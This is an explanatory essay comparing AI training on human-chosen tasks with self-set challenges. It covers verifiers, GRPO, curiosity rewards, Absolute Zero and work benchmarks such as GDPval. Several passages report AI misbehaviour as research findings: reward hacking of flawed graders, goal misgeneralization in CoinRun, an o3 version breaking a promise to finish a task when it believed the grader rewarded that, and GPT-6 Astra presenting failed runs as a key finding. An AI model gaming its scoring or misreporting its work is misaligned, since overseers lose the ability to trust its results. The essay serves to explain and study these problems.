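# Training AI on Problems People Care About or on Challenges It Sets Itself

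## Who sets the problems, who marks the answers, and what the system already knows

Modern AI systems learn partly by attempting tasks, receiving a score, and changing to score better next time. A *human-chosen task* is one that people select because they find it useful or interesting, such as paid work, a scientific question, or a piece of mathematics. A *self-set task* is one that the system generates or selects for itself because the task is new to it or because the system can learn from it. Developers use both, sometimes in the same system. People disagree about how each kind of task affects what a system can do, whether people can understand and work with it, and whether its goals have anything to do with human values.

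### Learning from data and learning from reward

The best-known AI systems today are language models, and their training starts with *pretraining*. Developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and audio, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. A neural network is a web of simple processing units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them whenever the network makes mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting *base model* has absorbed a good deal of what people know, along with their habits, including which questions they ask, how they lay out a proof and what they accept as a reason. A system's *human prior* is whatever it has absorbed from human-made data before a given stage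 of training begins.

*Reinforcement learning* usually comes later. The system takes an action or produces an answer and receives a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Nobody has to show it what it should have done. In some versions the reward reflects human preferences between answers. In others it comes from a *verifier*, a program that decides whether an answer is right, for example by running code the model has written or checking a proof line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to training done after the base model is built and to extra computation when the model is used. So the choice of practice problems matters more than it did when most of the gains came from larger base models.

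Verifiers also make mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematical checkers that reject a correct answer because its format is unfamiliar. Where no exact check exists, developers often use another language model as the judge, and some of these judges have given credit to responses that consisted only of punctuation. A system that learns to exploit such errors is *reward hacking*, meaning that it scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

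An *extrinsic reward* is a training signal for reaching a goal that someone outside the system has set. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares such goals to the ones that supervisors or employers set. An *intrinsic reward* is a signal computed from the system's own learning or experience. The terms come from psychology. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) explains that the psychologists Ryan and Deci called motivation intrinsic when a person does something for the satisfaction of doing it, and extrinsic when the person wants a separate outcome. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a student who does mathematics homework because it is interesting and a classmate who does it for the grade.

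A machine needs a formula in place of a student's interest. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, requires that the formula use only what the machine observes during its lifetime, not hidden facts about its environment. An engineer still writes the formula, so "intrinsic" describes its inputs and does not mean that the machine came up with the motive itself.

Surprise is the simplest such formula. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) had an agent predict what it would observe after each action and rewarded it by the size of its error (the squared distance between the prediction and what it saw). The agent therefore sought out places it could not yet predict. But some things are unpredictable and teach nothing. The researchers put a television that the agent controlled into a virtual maze to show that an agent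 which is itself a source of randomness can keep rewarding itself without making progress.

One way round this is to reward *learning progress*, which measures how fast a system is getting better at predicting or doing something. Random static keeps producing large errors that never shrink, so learning progress on it is zero. It is also zero for a task the system has already mastered. That leaves the tasks in between, where the system can still improve. Designers can also mix the two kinds of reward, commonly as a weighted sum in which one number sets how much curiosity counts relative to the assigned goal.

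In *self-play*, a system's opponent, partner or task-setter is a copy of itself or the same system in another role. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard example, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which was trained on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its network takes a board position and estimates how promising each move is and how the game will probably end. A search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead and choose moves for both sides. The rules of the game determine the final result, which is scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then moves the network's forecast towards the actual result and its move preferences towards those produced by the search, and the adjusted network plays the next games. The opponent improves as fast as the player does, so the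 practice does not become too easy.

Language models can do something similar with questions in place of chess positions. A *proposer* writes tasks and a *solver* attempts them, and the same model may play both roles. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which the tasks are small programming puzzles and the verifier is a program that runs the code.

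### Three choices that are easy to confuse

"The system taught itself" can mean at least three things: that it made up its own problems, that no person marked its answers, or that it started with no human knowledge. These are separate design choices. Yang and colleagues treat the first two as separate axes, who determines the tasks and environments and where feedback comes from. They sort training methods into five levels by how much continuing human involvement each needs. They warn that these levels do not measure the human prior, meaning how much human knowledge went into the system at the start, so the prior needs a separate column.

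| System | Where the tasks come from | What counts as success | Human prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Positions from games against itself, in games that people invented | Win, draw or loss under human-made rules | None beyond the rules; no human games |
| Curiosity-driven game player | Whatever it seeks out inside video games that people designed | Its own prediction error | None from human play |
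| Language model trained on human mathematics problems | People | A match with a known answer | Very large: pretraining on human text |
| Language model that writes its own coding tasks | The model itself | Running the code; for writing tasks, also how much the model stands to learn | Very large: pretraining on human text |

The rows show that one choice does not determine the others. The mathematics model and the coding model both start with training on human writing, and a program checks the answers of both, but people wrote the problems only for the mathematics model. AlphaZero and the coding model both practise on problems they make themselves, but AlphaZero began with random connection strengths, while the coding model had already been trained on a large amount of human writing. The "zero data" in the subtitle of *Absolute Zero* refers only to the later stage of training.

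A model's prior knowledge makes it harder to tell what an experiment shows. If the coding model's reasoning is easy for people to follow, it may have picked up that style in pretraining rather than from self-set tasks. It is also hard to tell how broadly the training itself carries over. AlphaZero's designers used one learning method for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. A language model that practises on code and then improves at mathematics looks far more general, but it had already read a lot of mathematics. Prior knowledge can even produce gains that have little to do with the reward. Yang and colleagues report that in some settings a model improved when rewards were random or given only for correct formatting, and they attribute this partly to what the base model already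 contained.

Even within a single column, the answer is not always simply "human" or "not human". An automatic marker for mathematics problems usually compares the model's answer with one that a person supplied, so each new problem still takes human effort. People also influence training through the design of the environment. Burda and colleagues used the game score only to evaluate their curious agent, never to train it, and even removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can leak information about the score. With the better of their two main set-ups, the agent still scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games they tried, though it did worse than random play in a few. They suggest that game designers are good at arranging a world so that the next new thing is also the next step towards winning. If that is right, the agent was following a course that people had laid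 out, and the result is weaker evidence of how curiosity would fare in a world that nobody had designed for a player.

### The training objective and the learned goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a system rewarded for one thing can learn to pursue another. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran quite skilfully to the end of the level.

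The reward was correct, since the agent earned points only for collecting coins. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points on every training level, so training gave the agent no reason to learn one rather than the other. This differs from reward hacking, where the score itself is flawed, and the remedy is different too. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin much more reliably. The selection of practice problems therefore affects an agent's skill and also determines which possible goals training can distinguish.

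In another of the team's games, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and it needed keys to open them. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though this gained it nothing. The designers had meant collecting keys to be an *instrumental goal*, something an agent wants only as a means, but the agent behaved as if it were a *final goal*, something an agent wants for its own sake.

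These are small agents in toy worlds, and "wanting" here is shorthand for a pattern of behaviour. The same problem is harder to deal with in language models, because a capable model can form beliefs about how its trainers score it. As long as the scoring program rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows their intentions will behave identically to one that does whatever is rewarded. To separate the two, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that had no safety training, and trained copies of them on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. A version from late in the run broke an explicit promise in order to finish a coding task 87% of the time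 when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned the reverse. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more responsive to what it thought the grader rewarded, though the size of the trend varied from test to test.

Earlier training also affects a system's goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek one coloured shape in a maze and then, in a second stage, a different one. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change what the agents finally preferred. Although agents in a maze are very different from language models, the finding is a reason to consider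 the human prior when asking where a system's goals come from, as well as its abilities.

### The question and five answers to it

The central question has three parts. Which source of problems leads to greater and broader abilities? Which leads to a system whose methods and results people can understand and use? And does either tie a system's goals to human values? The answer to one part may not hold for the others. For example, a system could become very capable by working on problems it invented, yet use methods people can't understand. Even a system people do understand could have goals that conflict with human values.

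*Open-ended learning* is learning meant to keep producing new and learnable things without a final goal. *Interestingness* is whatever makes a problem worth attention beyond being solvable and new. Part of the dispute is over whose judgement of interestingness should count. Five positions have emerged.

- Train on problems people care about, because such problems teach useful abilities and keep the system's thinking and its aims close to ours.
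- Let the system set its own challenges, because human problems are limited in supply and difficulty, and a learner that can always find its own next step need not stop where its teachers do.
- Let the system generate challenges but filter them by human interest, using a *human anchor* (a fixed set of human problems, examples or judgements) to steer it away from the endless supply of tasks that are new, solvable and pointless.
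- Make curiosity a final goal, because a machine that values understanding for its own sake would have a good value already, whatever problems it worked on.
- Expect good values from neither kind of task, because practice at solving problems builds ability, and concern for people has to come from somewhere else.

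## The case for training on problems people care about

People who favour human-chosen tasks argue that a model should practise the work it is meant to do. A firm that wants a model to prepare tax returns can train it on tax returns, rather than hope that skill at something else will carry over. Accountants already know what a good return looks like, so they can judge the model's returns. A mistake in a tax return also costs somebody money, so somebody will look for it.

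A puzzle that nobody needs solved has no users to catch mistakes in the answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake of the kind that users catch. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gave leading models tasks from its own staff's jobs and judged the work as it would an employee's. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the blanks as a key finding about those models' abilities. A program that checked only for a finished report with correct arithmetic might well have passed the work.

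Supporters can extend the argument to the goals a model learns. The CoinRun agent learned to run right instead of to get the coin because, in its practice levels, running right always led to the coin. Real work exposes such differences all the time. If a model closes a customer's complaint without solving the problem, the customer will write in again. This is the weakest part of the case, though, because a second complaint changes the model only if someone turns it into a reward, and models can learn reward hacking on human-chosen tasks too.

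### From a marked answer to a lesson

Laboratories can act on this view most easily in mathematics and programming, where people have written many problems that a program can mark. The method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Yang and colleagues set out the arithmetic of one widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the verifier gives each a score, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an *advantage*:

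advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, with a cap on how far a single update can move the model. People supply the problem and its answer, but nobody has to read the eight attempts.

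If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns from a problem only while some of its attempts succeed and others fail.

Paid work seldom consists of questions with one answer, so a developer who wants to train a model on it needs an environment. In the general form Yang and colleagues describe, the model sees part of a situation (a screen, for instance, but not the database behind it), acts, sees what has changed, and continues until the task ends. To imitate a job, a designer would have to supply the starting files, the software and a scoring rule. Sometimes scoring is easy because a program can check the result, such as whether a customer's record now has the right address. Otherwise, people can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for good work, and have a language model apply it. In long tasks,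 it is also hard to tell which step caused a mistake. A wrong figure on the last page may come from a file the model misread at the start.

### GDPval: turning occupations into tasks

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) show in detail how to derive a list of tasks from an economy. They built the test at OpenAI to evaluate models rather than train them, but anyone building training tasks from paid work would face the same choices.

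They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they looked for the mainly digital occupations that account for the most pay. They had a language model, GPT-4o, classify every task on the US Department of Labor's list for each occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on the relevant, important and frequent ones. That left 44 occupations, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year.

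People with at least four years' experience in those occupations, and 14 on average, then wrote tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a *deliverable*, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. An expert would need seven hours for the average task and several weeks for the longest. Other experts reviewed each task about five times on average, and the writers revised it between reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has released 220 of them.

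Experts from the same occupation graded the work by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the first round, and graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the human expert's or better. That figure includes ties, so two equally good workers would each score at least 50%. The best model of the time was therefore still a little behind the experts.

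The graders also noticed flaws that no answer key covers. More than half of the PDFs that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced had stray black squares in them. A client would have sent such a document back, but a check of the final figure alone would have missed the squares. When the researchers prompted the model to turn its files into images and check the layout, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

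Those results date from autumn 2025, and several generations of models have come out since. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, dropped its own version of GDPval from its main index in October 2026.

Newer tests of paid work suggest that models can do much of a task well and still fall short of a finished job. On Epoch's tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee, but Hong and colleagues write that a manager would have rejected every piece of work or asked for changes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with the next versions, and again no model met the standard. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs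 that match industry standards". Both could be right, since Epoch is one small employer with exacting habits and OpenAI may have had different standards in mind.

People also disagree about which work to include. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), writing for the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, say they think it is a mistake to choose test tasks by share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where an expensive model repays its cost. So their test covers fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, property and insurance. The best model scored 12% on it at launch in early November 2026. Later that month, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) listed GDPval among the tests they think cover the wrong fields.

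The phrase "problems people care about" doesn't specify which people, so anyone choosing the problems has to decide whose to include. GDPval selects work by wages, and Kan and colleagues select it by expected revenue. Neither method would select the work of looking after a parent at home.

These scores don't show what the models practised on. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest only that training could make models more thorough at such tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which could involve a great deal of practice on office work or hardly any. No leading laboratory seems to have published how much of its training consists of tasks modelled on jobs, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train a model specifically to do well on a benchmark, and then the score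 can rise faster than the skill. Partly for this reason, Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests whose questions or answers are private.

### The tasks that a program can mark

Training on problems people care about also requires a way to score the attempts. GRPO needs a score for every answer in every group. GDPval collected nine expert comparisons for each of its 220 released tasks, and one comparison took more than an hour, so measuring a single model once took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. Expert grading is therefore too slow for training a model at any scale.

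Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automatic grader. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. That is close enough for quick measurements, though the researchers do not consider the grader a full substitute for people. It would be less reliable in training, because the model would learn to produce whatever the grader overrates.

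Developers therefore always have a reason to prefer tasks with answer keys, and a collection of "useful" problems can turn over time into a collection of problems that can be graded, without anyone deciding that it should. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They are writing about evaluations, especially attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research. In their first open-ended test, leading AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers rejected without hesitation.

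Hong and colleagues found a similar imbalance in office work, where the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement. When Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked to design a chart, it crammed in so much information that the chart failed to communicate. Epoch's designer produced a plain, readable one.

Selecting training tasks that can be marked is a plausible cause of the gap, but not a proven one. Open-ended work may be harder for a model because it depends on things that nobody has written down, and different practice problems would not change that. Yang and colleagues point out that many tasks that matter in practice have no exact check. Rubrics and language-model judges can score some of these tasks, but the scores are only a proxy for what people want.

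Even GDPval, which was meant to get away from exam questions, has the same bias. It leaves out manual work and work that relies on private data, talking to other people or a lot of tacit knowledge. Each request comes with its full context, whereas in an actual job, finding out what the client needs can take a good part of the week. The models did worse when they were given less context.

One reply is that marking will improve. AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis added to its index in September 2026, sets projects that would take weeks and come with thousands of files. It combines a rubric with side-by-side comparison, so the quality of the analysis and presentation counts as well as the checkable results. But a marking method good enough to rank finished models may become unreliable once models are trained to score well on it, and AA-Briefcase has so far been used only for ranking.

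A better reply is that the objection concerns what counts as success and has little to do with who sets the tasks. A system that writes its own problems also needs a verifier. The Absolute Zero Reasoner sets itself programming puzzles because a computer can check them by running them. If tasks that can be marked crowd out the rest, they will do so whoever sets them, but when a person set the task, at least somebody knows what the marking left out. I would give that advantage some weight only where developers actually go back and ask that person.

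### Famous problems and what made them interesting

Mathematics should be where this view does best, since mathematicians choose their problems with care and a program can check a proof line by line. But in September 2026, a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, protested (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark.

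The medallists argue that people valued famous problems because nobody could solve them without new ideas, so a solution was a sure sign that someone had some. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. Solving problems, the medallists write, is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. An AI company that rushes to announce a solution may not write it up, credit earlier work or identify what was new. Supervisors also give students problems to help them develop, and a finished answer does not help with that.

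The lesson for training applies beyond mathematics. Solutions and insight used to come together, as the coin and the right-hand end of the level did in CoinRun. A proof checker rewards the solution whether or not the proof contains an idea that people can use elsewhere. A laboratory can therefore train on the problems mathematicians care about without rewarding the insight they hoped to gain from them.

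Not every mathematician accepts the premise. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who, like him, seek understanding largely in order to solve problems. For the second group, an answer is much more than a proxy for understanding. M. Levent Doğan, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for their output of papers. Doğan thinks it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing what universities rewarded.

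The most obvious benefit of the 2026 results to mathematicians is the results themselves. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind who wrote the other response, argues that mathematicians can build on a computer-verified machine proof. They already use theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Nguyen adds that finding a celebrated problem to be not especially hard is itself a discovery. His employer has an interest in the matter, but his point about using undigested theorems holds regardless.

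It is harder to say whether mathematicians also understand more than they did. The medallists grant that AI could speed up real understanding, and both sides are mostly arguing about what will happen. Gowers's experience is mixed. Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that has studied how people find proofs, hoping to teach computers to do the same. Language models now find interesting proofs without that research, which removes one of its main motives, but Gowers still thinks the question is worth pursuing.

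Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", roughly those that make clear why anyone would think of each step. The proposal concerns human careers, but a laboratory could in principle reward a model for the same thing. The laboratory would then need a way to judge whether an explanation had enlightened anyone, which a proof checker cannot do. Using a model of what people find interesting as a filter would raise much the same difficulty.

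### When human problems stop teaching

Under GRPO, a problem stops providing a training signal once a model gets every attempt right, because every advantage is then zero. This limits how long any fixed set of problems stays useful. Problem sets that people wrote to be very hard are reaching that point. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. These are tests, but training problems of the same difficulty would be of little use to those models.

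People can write harder problems, but past the level of the best experts, grading the answers becomes as much of an obstacle as writing the problems. Yang and colleagues note that evaluators may then need a model's help to find the errors. Patwardhan and colleagues describe GDPval as having no upper limit, because they could replace the human deliverable with one from a strong model and keep comparing. But a human grader would still have to judge which of two pieces of work is better when both are beyond anything the grader could produce.

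Defenders of human-chosen tasks can answer that such tasks will not run out, because people care about many things they cannot do. A doctor who does not know how to cure a disease can still see that the patients have recovered, and a proof checker can verify a proof that no mathematician would have found.

However, an important problem may make poor practice. If all eight attempts at it fail, the advantages are zero again. The model needs problems that it can solve some of the time, and once it surpasses its teachers, they cannot easily guess which problems those are.

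Gowers recalls learning from a problem that was far too hard. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to another cube, and likewise for every higher power. The attempt would have earned no marks. But Gowers simplified the problem, first to cubes alone and then to the gaps between successive cubes, and noticed that the gaps between those gaps (12, 18, 24) increase by 6 each time. When the same idea came up in lessons later, Gowers understood it much better for having found it alone. The learning came from smaller exercises that Gowers made up while working on Fermat's problem.

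## The case for letting a system set its own challenges

The small exercises Gowers invented as a child worked because they were barely within his reach. A teacher would have had to guess at his limits. People who favour self-set tasks think a machine is better placed than its teachers to find such exercises, because it can record what it predicted or attempted and how each attempt turned out. It can also keep finding them after it has surpassed every human teacher. But an engineer first has to turn "barely within reach" into a number, and the obvious way of doing so fails.

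### The trouble with rewarding surprise

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built some of the first curious programs around 1990. They predicted their next sensory inputs from everything they had seen and done before, and they earned a curiosity reward in proportion to their errors, as Schmidhuber (2008) recalls in *Driven by Compression Progress*. With the squared error that Burda and colleagues used, the reward for looking at a screen is:

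reward = sum over all pixels of (what the agent saw − what it predicted)²

Suppose an agent can look at either of two screens, each with 1,000 pixels that are black (0) or white (1). One screen always shows the same pattern, and the other shows new random noise every second. The agent knows nothing about either screen at first, so it predicts 0.5 for every pixel. Each prediction is off by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. The reward is the total squared error, so it is 250 for either screen.

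As the agent keeps looking at the pattern, its error might fall to 100, then 20, then 0, and the reward falls with it. For the noise, the best possible prediction remains 0.5, so every look earns another 250. An agent that maximises this reward will end up watching the noise forever. Burda and colleagues' television was the same kind of trap, and a robot outdoors would encounter many others, such as leaves moving in the wind.

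The 1990 design could fall into such traps because, as Schmidhuber writes, it "optimistically assumed" that the predictor would improve whenever its error was high.

Learning progress drops that assumption and measures the improvement itself:

reward = earlier error − current error

The system now receives a reward of 250 − 100 = 150 for its second look at the pattern, 80 for the third, 20 for the fourth, and nothing after that. For the noise, it receives 250 − 250 = 0 from the start, apart from random variation in the measurements.

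The new formula does not make the choice easy, because a very hard pattern looks exactly like noise until the learner makes some progress on it. A cipher that takes a month to crack would give no reward for a month and then a large one in an afternoon, but an agent that goes by recent progress would have given up long before then. The same thing happens in GRPO when all eight attempts at a problem fail.

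### Counting bits

Schmidhuber also expressed the idea in terms of compression, which gives it a common unit, the bit. A learner need not store in full what it can predict. In information theory, an event to which the learner gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to record. A pixel that is equally likely to be black or white therefore takes one bit, and a screen of 1,000 such pixels takes 1,000 bits. If the learner predicts 97% of the pixels correctly and gives each prediction a probability of 0.97, the average falls to about 0.2 bits per pixel, or roughly 200 bits for the screen.

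*Compression progress* is the saving that comes from learning:

reward = bits needed to encode the experience before the update − bits needed after it

| Experience | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random data | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A newly found pattern | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| A pattern the learner already knows | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The bit count has to include whatever the learner stores to do the compressing. Otherwise the learner could memorise a screen of noise, encode it in zero bits, and receive 1,000 bits of reward without learning anything useful.

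In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) describes an ideal learner that, given this reward, would always choose the action that begins the sequence with the greatest expected progress over the rest of its life, within the limits of its compressor and its method for improving that compressor. Such a learner, he writes, "will get bored by things that already are compressible."

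Under this definition, how interesting something is depends on the learner. The first thousand binary digits of pi look like coin flips to a learner that has never encountered pi. If the learner discovers a formula for pi, a short program can replace the whole list, and the reward is large. After that, the same digits bring no reward. A fixed list of problems can't adapt to what a learner already knows, which is much of the reason some people want machines to choose their own.

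However, the formula doesn't account for what people care about. A regularity in wallpaper earns the same reward as a law of physics if both save the same number of bits. Defenders can answer that a law of physics applies to far more of what a learner will see, and so saves more bits in the long run. That answer is good for a learner that operates in the physical world for a long time, but weaker for a program that operates only inside a simulation or a programming language, where the regularities that save the most bits may not interest anyone outside.

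### From where to look to what to attempt

Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2011) produces its own problems to solve, whereas a curiosity reward guides an agent's attention but does not by itself produce a problem. The program searches through pairs of a new task and a change to its own problem-solver. It accepts a pair if the changed solver can do both the new task and every task accepted before, and the unchanged solver could not do the new one. Because the search starts with the simplest pairs, the program tends to add the easiest task it cannot yet do.

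PowerPlay keeps adding skills without forgetting old ones. Guaranteeing this takes a lot of computation, because the program must make sure that each change leaves all the old skills intact. Trivial tasks can also easily satisfy the acceptance rule, because any task that the old solver failed qualifies.

### A model that writes puzzles for itself

Language models made it much easier to propose challenges, since a model trained on a lot of code can write a plausible new programming puzzle in seconds. Zhao and colleagues built the Absolute Zero Reasoner on this ability. They worried that good human-made problems are scarce, and that a system may learn little from such problems once it has surpassed the people who wrote them.

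Each of its puzzles has three parts: a program, an input, and the program's output for that input. For example, a program that returns the second-largest number in a list returns 4 when given 4, 9 and 2. The system makes a puzzle by hiding one of the parts.

- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input and must predict the output, which here is 4.
- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output and must find an input that would produce it. The list 4, 9, 2 is correct, but so is 4, 5. The verifier therefore runs the program on the solver's input and checks that 4 comes out.
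- **Induction.** The solver sees several inputs with their outputs, along with a short description, and must write the program. It sees only half of the pairs. The verifier also tries the other half, so a program that merely lists the answers it was shown will fail.

In each round, the model, as proposer, looks at a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a different one. For deduction and abduction, it writes a program and an input. For induction, it takes a program from an earlier puzzle and writes new inputs and a description.

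The Python interpreter then runs the program. The system discards the puzzle if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses software packages that could do damage, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the program's output becomes the correct answer, so nobody has to write an answer key. The process started from a single program that returns its input unchanged, and the researchers say the model could have managed without it.

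The same model now attempts the puzzle as solver. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −0.5, and one in the wrong format −1. The researchers calculate advantages much as in GRPO, except that they compare each score with the average for the same role and puzzle type rather than with other attempts at the same problem. Two roles and three puzzle types give six averages.

The most important part of the design is the proposer's reward. The solver tries a puzzle several times, and the proposer earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or never does. In all other cases it earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. With eight tries, the rewards look like this:

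| Successes in 8 tries | Success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues write that the reward favours tasks "of moderate difficulty, where the solver occasionally succeeds". "Occasionally succeeds" fits the formula better than "moderate difficulty", because the proposer gets the highest reward for the hardest puzzle the solver can solve at all, and considerably less for one the solver gets right half the time. A designer could favour moderate difficulty by multiplying the success rate by the failure rate, which gives 0.25 for four successes in eight attempts and about 0.11 for one.

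The researchers describe this reward as an estimate of how much the model would improve by practising on a puzzle, but the formula only measures how well the solver does now. To measure actual learning progress, they would have had to train on each puzzle and then test the model again, which would take far more computation. Their formula partly brings back the noise trap. For example, a program could put its input through thousands of steps of scrambling arithmetic and return one of eight numbers. It gives the same output every time, so it passes the check for randomness. The solver can't follow the arithmetic, so it would guess right one time in eight and learn nothing. Over eight tries, the proposer would still earn about 0.53 on average for this puzzle, slightly more than the 0.50 for a puzzle that the solver understands half the time.

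That is a weakness in the formula, but the model did not necessarily find it. The proposer starts out writing programs like those people write, and the runs improved the model a good deal.

### How far the puzzles took it

The main experiments used small models from the Qwen2.5 family, with about seven billion adjustable connections each. Zhao and colleagues tested them on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems. People had made all of these problems, and the self-play used none of them. The researchers compared the results with those of models other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on tasks chosen by people. The overall score is the average of the coding score and the mathematics score.

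| Model | Human-made training examples | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before self-play | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1-12k | 12,000 (coding) | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 (mathematics) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 (coding and mathematics) | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

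The self-taught model had the best overall score, 1.8 points ahead of Open-Reasoner-Zero. It was also the best at coding, though by only 0.3 points. Training on puzzles it wrote for itself made it a good all-rounder, but in mathematics it remained behind several models trained on human mathematics problems, so those problems were still the better choice for anyone who mainly wanted mathematical ability.

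The gain in mathematics is the most striking result, because the model had practised only on code. It improved by 15.2 points, and a version built on the general-purpose Qwen model improved by 10.9. Models trained on human-made coding problems gained just 0.65 points in mathematics on average. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that a model learns more general reasoning from puzzles it sets itself.

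The comparison is less lopsided than the 0.65 average suggests, because four of the six models behind it had much less room to improve. They started from Qwen's "Instruct" version, which its makers had already trained to follow instructions and which scored 37.0 in mathematics before the training on coding problems. The other two started from the same Coder model as the Absolute Zero Reasoner and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far short of its 15.2. But the Absolute Zero Reasoner finished only about two points above where the Instruct version began, so some of its gain may be mathematical ability that the model already had from pretraining and that other methods can also bring out.

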